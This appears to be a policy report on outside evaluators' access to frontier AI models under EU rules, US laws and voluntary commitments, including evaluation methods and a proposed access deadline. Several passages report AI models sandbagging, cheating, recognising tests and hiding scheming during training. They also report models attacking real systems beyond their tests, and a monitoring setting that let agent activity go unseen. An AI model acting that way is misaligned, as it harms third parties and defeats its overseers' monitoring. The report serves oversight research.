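Signatories also promise to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market. The access covers the most capable released version, its chains of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. A "similarly safe or safer" model is again exempt. Developers must publish their criteria for assessing applications, so the Bologna researchers could apply with their own question.

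The developer may not train its models on the tests without permission, or retaliate against the evaluators with lawsuits or technical blocks because of the testing or the findings. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger public safety, and they must follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

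This is the most useful promise in the Code for researchers, but it sets no fixed period for the developer to answer an application or open access. The developer also decides how many evaluators are adequate. A rejected applicant can tell the AI Office but has no appeal under the Code. Breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine, though the Commission could treat a broken promise as evidence of a breach of the Act.

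### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in this category (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the additional duties. PPC Land (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says "by January 2027". OpenAI's EU establishment is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán will decide on researchers' applications.

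Article 40 will then apply to OpenAI as it does to Google or TikTok. If the Bologna team filed on 4 January 2027, the 80 working days for the decision would end in late April, not counting any extension or objection, and OpenAI might have replaced the model by then.

#### Which parts of ChatGPT the law covers

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the 159.1 million users are those of its search function. It notes that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and compares this to Snapchat's designation, which rested on its social network and not on its messaging.

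They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess together with those of search. Even if that argument fails, they expect the risk assessment to extend to the model, because its training data and design affect the information people receive. But OpenAI has the duty to assess those risks, and researchers still have to show that they need particular data.

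The research must also address certain kinds of risk. The list in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and minors, but not loss of control over AI. A study of whether ChatGPT answers questions about self-harm safely in tests but less safely with real teenagers would easily fit the list. It would be much harder to justify studying whether a model would sabotage research inside OpenAI, unless the applicants could connect this to public security in the EU.

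#### Data, but perhaps not the model

Article 40 gives researchers access to "data". In the text that Prighter reproduces, a company must also explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, but only to the Commission or the national coordinator. The delegated regulation's examples of data that researchers can request do not mention models or weights.

The table gives the likeliest reading for an alignment study. No authority has yet ruled on any of these requests.

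| Request to OpenAI | Within reach? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Records of real conversations | Probably | They resemble the histories of what users saw; privacy would require strict security |
| Results of tests before a feature's launch | Probably | The delegated regulation lists data on such tests |
| Stored chains of thought | Uncertain | They are data if OpenAI keeps them, but it could claim trade secrets |
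| New runs of the current model | Uncertain | A run creates new data, while the right seems to concern data that already exist |
| An unreleased model | Probably not | It is not yet part of the service whose risks the researchers may study |
| Model weights | Probably not | OpenAI could cite both security and trade secrets |

An objection must come with an alternative, so OpenAI might refuse to hand over weights but offer test results or a controlled interface. A coordinator could still get a useful compromise even when the original request was excessive.

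Researchers can also ask OpenAI directly for data publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface. It isn't clear what that includes, since most conversations are private. If it covers the answers anyone can get by typing a question, researchers could collect them automatically and in large numbers, and the Commission's ruling against X's ban on scraping would help them. They would still see only the consumer product, with all its safeguards, and OpenAI could change the model during the study.

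Some applicants are already trying to study AI through Article 40. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that the research group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted-researcher access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. Weller said 12 days later that no application had succeeded, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have meant a pending application. PPC Land reports that applicants in Germany had withdrawn six of the eight applications that the country's coordinator received by the end of 2025.

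The designation also covers only one service. A developer whose chatbot has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU does not have to give researchers access under Article 40, no matter how capable its model is.

### California and New York

American states have continued to pass AI laws even though the Trump administration wants to remove regulation it considers burdensome, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. The two main state laws on frontier models require companies to publish and report information, but neither gives outsiders access to a model.

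Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none did. The law lets the public compare companies, but it doesn't require any of them to give evaluators access.

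New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and creates its own oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
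| Time limit for a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Access to models for outsiders | None | None |

Both laws set fixed deadlines for the company to report incidents to the state, whereas the EU's rules on model access set no fixed deadlines. Incidents include cases in which a model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A state official could therefore learn of a serious alignment failure within days.

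Researchers would wait longer and see less. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish an anonymised summary once a year. From that summary, the Bologna team might learn that deception had occurred, but probably not in which model or how anyone noticed.

The rules may become stricter. In September 2026, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentioned further California bills on AI safety, some of which cover audits.

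### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law that gives outsiders access to frontier models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

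- The FRONTIER Act began as a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The July version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so auditors might have to measure a company largely against its own promises.
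- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would reverse companies' usual incentive to delay access, because they couldn't sell a model until the government had tested it. The regulator would then face pressure to move quickly, much as the FDA's drug reviewers do, and might approve a model too soon.

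Evaluators who work permanently inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, wouldn't have to request access for each new model. They could follow a model through training and see versions that the company later discards. But they would work for the government. None of these provisions would let a university team apply for access to study its own question.

On 9 September, OpenAI asked congressional offices to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", IAPP reported. But the proposals have little time left in the current Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

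### Voluntary commitments

The nearest deadline in any of these arrangements is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

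A company can meet this deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, who might not see a model until much later. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors hired on time may start before they know all the standards they have to check. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. They could still discover a great deal, because they may see internal records that no outside researcher could request. How much the public learns will depend on the auditors' contracts.

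The accord is voluntary, so it carries no fine for missing the date. A company that missed it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a tougher stance from the administration. This pressure is more credible because there are only six signatories, and reporters can ask each company in January who its auditors are.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is looser. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

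### Who can enter, and who has a right to

The table separates access for governments, for evaluators whom the developer selects, and for independent researchers.

| Law or commitment | Who gets access | To what | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Government and its appointed experts | Documents and the model, possibly including weights | Date in each request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
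| Code of Practice, before release | Evaluators the developer appoints | The model and, where appropriate, its internals | Before release; 20 business days of work as an example | None of its own |
| Code of Practice, after release | Evaluators whose applications the developer accepts | The released model and the version with the fewest safeguards | No limit | None of its own |
| DSA, for ChatGPT | Independent researchers | Data on systemic risks | 80 working days for the decision, then the date in the order | Up to 6% of turnover |
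| DSA, for ChatGPT | Independent researchers | Publicly accessible data | "Without undue delay" | Up to 6% of turnover |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody; the states receive reports | No model access | No access date | Fines for breaking the reporting rules |
| Federal proposals | Mainly government; auditors in the FRONTIER Act | Models and companies' safety practices | Not in force | Not in force |
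| White House accord | Auditors the developer hires | Depends on the contract | Hired by 31 December 2026 | None |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Not fixed | No limit | None |

Only the DSA gives independent researchers a right of access. Under the Code, developers promise free access after release, which would suit most alignment studies better because it covers the model itself. But researchers depend on the developer to keep that promise.

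If the Bologna team wants to study a model in ChatGPT, it should probably apply under both the Code and Article 40. It could run controlled tests and read the chains of thought under the Code, and request records of real conversations under Article 40. Real conversations contain fewer signs of a test, so the team needs both kinds of evidence to find out whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. But the two applications go to different bodies, and the team may get access to the model months before it gets the records, or get the records only after OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

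## How much time and access alignment evaluation takes

If a developer accepts the Bologna team's application and gives them access to its model, the researchers still have no data, unlike a team that receives a platform's records. They have to create it by running the model, so the results depend on how well they design the tests and how hard they work to bring out what the model can do.

### What an evaluator does

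The team starts by building situations in which a misaligned model could do harm. To study sabotage, it might give the model a folder of research code, an ordinary task and a chance to corrupt the results without anyone noticing. If a tool in the test breaks, the team can learn little from the model's behaviour and has to repair the test and run it again.

An alignment evaluation has to establish what the model can do at full effort. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because its safety training makes it refuse, or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. A sandbagging model would look less dangerous than it is. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked for sandbagging by using an AI to review the model's chain of thought. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025),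 the review helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging and caught many cases of cheating.

A model may behave well only because a task looks like a test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check for this, the Bologna team could write two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. Suppose the model cheats in 2% of runs with the signs and 4% of runs without them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 1,140 runs of each version. Even then, it can't be sure that the model didn't treat the realistic version as a test too.

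Rare behaviour takes more runs. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Evaluators need 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If each run lasts two hours and the developer allows 50 at a time, this takes five days of continuous testing. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would take 50 days. Allowing 500 runs at a time would cut this to five days, so the number of simultaneous runs can matter as much as the number of days of access.

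Some failures are common enough to show up quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those runs were enough to reveal the problem, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Understanding the problem took longer, and Anthropic published its analysis of what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment 80 days after AISI reported it on 4 August 2026.

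That analysis depends on transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of them for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found this set in August while assembling material for METR, so METR's involvement helped uncover the omission before its own staff had read the missing files.

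Anthropic then ran a first filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. A person who spent a minute on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all. Evaluators have little choice but to use AI for this, though the reviewing model may overlook the same things as the closely related model that produced the transcript.

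The evaluator's last task is to check the developer's claims about its own model. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, citing a survey on internal use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Someone who saw only the published conclusion would not have known how little the survey supported it.

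### Levels of access

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss too much. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could send a million questions without using it.

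The table sets out what each kind of access adds. Evaluators often combine several.

| Access | Questions it can help answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | How does the model treat ordinary users? | What it could do without its safeguards |
| Queries to a version with fewer safeguards | Does a refusal hide a dangerous ability? | Whether the model is sandbagging |
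| Visible reasoning | Does the model mention a test, or plan to cheat or underperform? | Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer |
| Output probabilities and custom fine-tuning | How likely is a bad answer? Does further training bring out a hidden ability? | What happens inside the model |
| Weights and internal activations | Do internal signals suggest deception? Does altering them expose hidden behaviour? | Whether the evaluator has read the signals correctly |
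| Training records and internal test results | Has the model seen similar tests? Did the company publish only its better results? | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews and internal systems | Do safeguards work as described? How do employees use the model? | What staff don't know or don't mention |

Charnock and colleagues refine Casper's argument by separating access to the model, information about it, and time. They think none can fully replace another. An evaluator with the complete training data may still need the model's internals to find a backdoor, and one with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents. Casper also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't an independent test of the 2024 argument.

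They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, which they consider the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice, evaluators have at least 20 business days to query the model, see its reasoning and test a version with fewer safeguards. At the middle level, evaluators can also fine-tune the model, see its output probabilities and read a detailed description of the company's own test methods. The highest level gives them access to the model's internals and much of the information about its training, for more than 20 business days. They believe developers could offer the middle level now without serious security risks.

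Evidence for the highest level of access comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which researchers altered a model's internals and found dangerous behaviour that they had missed when they only asked it questions. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such methods on a closed commercial model. It's reasonable to expect the methods to work there too, but nobody had shown how much more they would reveal than a good set of queries asked while seeing the model's reasoning.

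METR's work on GPT-5 suggests that evaluators can learn a fair amount without access to a model's weights. METR read the model's reasoning and also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, but this confidence depended on OpenAI answering truthfully. Deeper access would have let METR check some of the answers itself.

The terms also need careful definition because researchers classify the same access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts model versions without safety training as "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, source code, logs and internal documents. Charnock and colleagues include them in ordinary black-box access. A contract that promised "black-box access" could therefore leave an evaluator without the version that matters most for finding hidden abilities.

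### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and raised one risk rating, for situations in which a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

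Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's argument on misalignment as a chain of eight claims. These include that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause much harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern how well safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, good results in its alignment tests are weaker evidence that the models are aligned.

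Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could therefore examine Anthropic's reasoning and the evidence in the report, but couldn't look for evidence Anthropic had left out.

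Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because of the limits of the models' capabilities and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, but public readers got a more favourable picture than the reviewers did.

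Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. That counts in the company's favour, since the review is unflattering. Still, evaluators who know the company can block publication may write more cautiously.

METR's agreement may not hold for long, because a conclusion that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, and the review came out 97 days later, on 20 October.

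METR had more access for a second review, which covered the report's section on automated research. It saw the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different subjects, so comparing them gives only limited evidence of what more access can change. Still, readers need to know about a possible early warning, and METR could assess it better with data that the company hadn't selected for a report.

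### What outside evaluators have received

Most well-documented engagements involve METR, which publishes its terms. Some were reviews of a developer's own documents. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other non-public material. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and also drew on its own earlier measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete.

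METR has also assessed whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four developers' internal use of AI. According to URIBurner's summary of the project, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the developers were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and the assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR also continued to test single models, and made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model's release (METR, 2026). METR's most extensive work at one company led to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

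Some engagements in the table tested capabilities or reviewed documents, and only part of the work was alignment evaluation in the strict sense.

| Evaluator | Model or subject | Timing | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and UK AISI (from Charnock and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Before release, 2025; less than a week | Queries | Results in Anthropic's system card, its report on the new model |
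| METR | GPT-5 | Before release, 2025 | Visible reasoning; OpenAI's answers to a checklist | METR published its findings |
| METR | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | After release, 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts; other non-public material | METR published its review and commented on the redactions |
| METR | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 | After release, early 2026 | Unredacted report; other non-public evidence | METR published reviews of both versions |
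| METR | Four developers' internal use of AI | One month, February to March 2026; not tied to a release | Companies' models and non-public information | Companies had no right to approve the joint report |
| UK AISI (from Anthropic) | Claude Mythos 5 | Reported in August 2026; 43 runs | Cybersecurity safeguards off; internet access on | AISI published its own incident report |
| METR | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Before release, 2026; 10 business days | Queries with visible reasoning; 212 benchmark scores; a questionnaire; one staff interview | Anthropic could review and edit the summary |
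| Jurkovic and colleagues | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Published October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR | Whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | October 2026; not tied to a release | Private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

The table can't show what is typical, because evaluators and companies that publish their terms may have better arrangements than others. But access before release was short even in these cases. Evaluators had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the 20 that the Code of Practice gives as an example, and less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of the example. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

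Evaluators have also worked inside companies to test how those companies supervise AI agents. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic in early 2026, had what METR (2026) calls "substantial access" to internal systems and information, and could ask staff questions. Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a three-week test at OpenAI in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. It ran from 21 July to 11 August and included access to OpenAI's codebase, internal documents and monitoring settings, and interviews with about a dozen staff.

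#### Employee-like access and its limits

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and that the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place inside the largest banks, though METR is there at the company's invitation.

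Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

The assessment that METR published three weeks later had looser limits on redaction, since Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and listed in general terms what it could and couldn't discuss. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders can't check METR's interpretation.

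OpenAI kept similar control over what two outside groups could publish about an incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the incident. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information (METR, 2026).

### What evaluators would do with more time

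Charnock and colleagues write about tests for dangerous capabilities, but most of what they say about time also applies to alignment. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run public benchmarks, try basic prompts and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a test that failed. With longer access, they can build tests for the particular model, correct mistakes and run each test enough times for reliable statistics, so they should miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms.

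A short access window probably limits alignment evaluation more than capability evaluation. A chemistry benchmark works on the next model with few changes, but a test of deception may stop working once a model has learned to recognise it. The evaluator then has to design a more realistic test, and a short window leaves no time for that.

Some kinds of access can save time. Evaluators who can see how likely each answer is need fewer runs to estimate how often a behavior occurs. Access to training records or internal systems takes up time, because evaluators have to study the records or learn how the systems work. A developer that adds a large archive on the last day of a two-week window formally deepens access but leaves evaluators too little time to use it.

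The main problem in METR's October review was limited access, which more time wouldn't have solved. Jurkovic and colleagues needed to see more than the internal report to judge the company's monitoring properly. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) says that the breadth of analysis and depth of access in its assessment of the four companies let it make a statement about risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

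Evaluators also want to keep access to a model version after its successor is released. If a developer withdraws a model soon after a worrying result, outsiders can't check whether the result was a fluke. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access important for independently repeating tests, and add that it makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise as well as access.

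### Why developers keep access short

The companies' public explanations are more about secrecy than time. Anthropic says that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions in METR's research assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is serious in this case, because competitors would want a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at one company, but it also means that the most informative evidence is often the hardest to publish.

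Charnock and colleagues describe the security risks of deeper access. An evaluator might work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities, or use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Someone who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They recommend controlled interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, temporary accounts, records of what each evaluator opened, and work on the developer's premises. These risks are a better reason to limit what evaluators can open than to limit how many days they have, because an evaluator who wanted to steal a design could probably do so in the first week.

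Longer access also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for misuse. The people who know the model best are likely to be busiest just before a release. A standard contract and a single contact person would save some of their time, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, but a small developer could still struggle to support several evaluations at once.

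The hardest objection to answer concerns the release schedule. If the developer waits four weeks for evaluators to finish, it loses four weeks of sales and may fall behind a competitor. If it keeps improving the model in the meantime, the evaluators may describe a different version from the one it releases. They could repeat their most important tests on the final version, but a late change might affect behaviour that those tests don't cover.

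METR would rather assess each company at regular intervals than examine one model just before its release. Evaluators would then avoid the rush before a launch, and they could also cover models that a company uses internally before release. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 by the time of the company's August report. An evaluator who arrived only for the public launch would have missed the weeks when that model was already writing software and generating training data inside the company.

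## Drafting an access deadline for frontier AI models

Developers have so far decided when outside evaluators get access and how long it lasts. A law could set both, but it would have to keep pace with model development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello.

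### How far the frontier moves during the wait

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For scale, Epoch reported in a brief of 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best.

Suppose a law gave researchers access to models on the DSA's timetable, and the Bologna team applied on Monday 4 January 2027 to test a new one. If every step took as long as the rules allow, the procedure would end after 233 days, on 25 August. By then the frontier would have moved by

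14 × 233 / 365 ≈ 8.9 points.

That is almost twice the margin by which Fable 5.2 set its record. Under a second law, the regulator has vetted the team in advance and the developer has 10 days to open access. The team starts on 14 January, by which time the frontier has moved about 0.4 points.

The table adds two periods from the EU's Code of Practice: the 20 working days given as an example of testing time, and the 30 business days for which a developer may normally withhold findings.

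| Stage | DSA timetable | Advance vetting and a 10-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access opens | 25 August 2027 (8.9 points) | 14 January 2027 (0.4 points) |
| Testing ends | 22 September 2027 (10.0 points) | 11 February 2027 (1.5 points) |
| Findings come out | 3 November 2027 (11.6 points) | 25 March 2027 (3.1 points) |

Under the second law, the developer's review of the findings takes 42 of the 80 days, more than access and testing combined. Shortening only the wait for access would leave that review period unchanged.

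The gap could be wider, because the 233 days leave out extensions and the company's delivery period. The trend is also an average, and the index measures what models can do, which is weak evidence of their alignment. An old alignment finding can stay useful for a long time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, increasingly sought reward for its own sake during training. Investigators found a similar drive in the models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. But a late report on an old model can't establish whether its successor is safe to release.

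Advance vetting lets the regulator do the slow work once for each team, before anyone requests access to a particular model, though it doesn't make that work faster.

### The starting event

An application works well as the event that starts the deadline period for a model already on sale. The researchers apply when they are ready, and both sides have a dated document. But nobody can apply to test a model that the developer hasn't disclosed.

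No one can dispute the date of a model's public release, but that date comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do its first damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor, and some models may never be released to the public.

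The end of training comes earlier but is hard to date, because a developer can keep adjusting a model after deploying it. Some warning signs also appear only during training. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of o3's training, the rate at which the model voiced suspicion of being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. They add that a model can show signs of scheming partway through training and hide them by the end. Evaluators can test saved versions while training continues, so these checks need not delay a release.

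A model's first internal use is probably the best event to count the deadline from, because the model then starts to write code and handle data inside the company. But only the developer knows the date. A law can partly solve this by requiring the developer to notify the regulator before it first uses the model, and counting the deadline from the day of the notice.

The sanction determines whether developers will send that notice promptly. A company that risks only a fine for missing the deadline wants the period to start as late as possible, but a company that can't use the model until evaluators have access has a reason to start the period early.

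### Who may test, and who vets them

In voluntary arrangements, the developer picks the evaluators. Anthropic looks for people who understand how evaluations go wrong and who own no shares in the company. It works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026.

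Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of models, is an example of how hard it can be to judge independence. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in favour of its independence.

No such price applies to METR, but it discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the rules for accountants. Charnock and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that banning everyone with past connections would exclude too many of the few people who can do the work. They prefer disclosing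 conflicts, rotating staff, and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator may join a developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit body to supervise them. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would be a good basis for advance vetting, but accreditation alone would still let a developer choose the friendliest accredited auditor. The regulator should therefore assign the evaluators for each new model.

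University teams need a separate route to access. The Bologna researchers want to investigate their own suspicion, and they may never be chosen for an official assessment. A law could provide two-year accreditation for such teams, let them add a colleague without reapplying, and give them the right to apply for access to any released model.

### The depth of access

A drafter could require "appropriate" access, list everything researchers must be able to access, or base outside researchers' access on what insiders have. Requiring "appropriate" access invites an argument over each request. A list is clearer, but it would go out of date as developers change how they build models.

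Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. The equal-access standard resembles the rule that a bank's interface for outside firms must work as well as its own online banking. The regulator doesn't have to know in advance which tools matter, because the developer's own safety staff already use them.

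During three weeks inside Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's systems mislabel an AI agent's activity, so that the monitoring missed it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the infrastructure. An evaluator who could only query the model would have had little chance of finding it.

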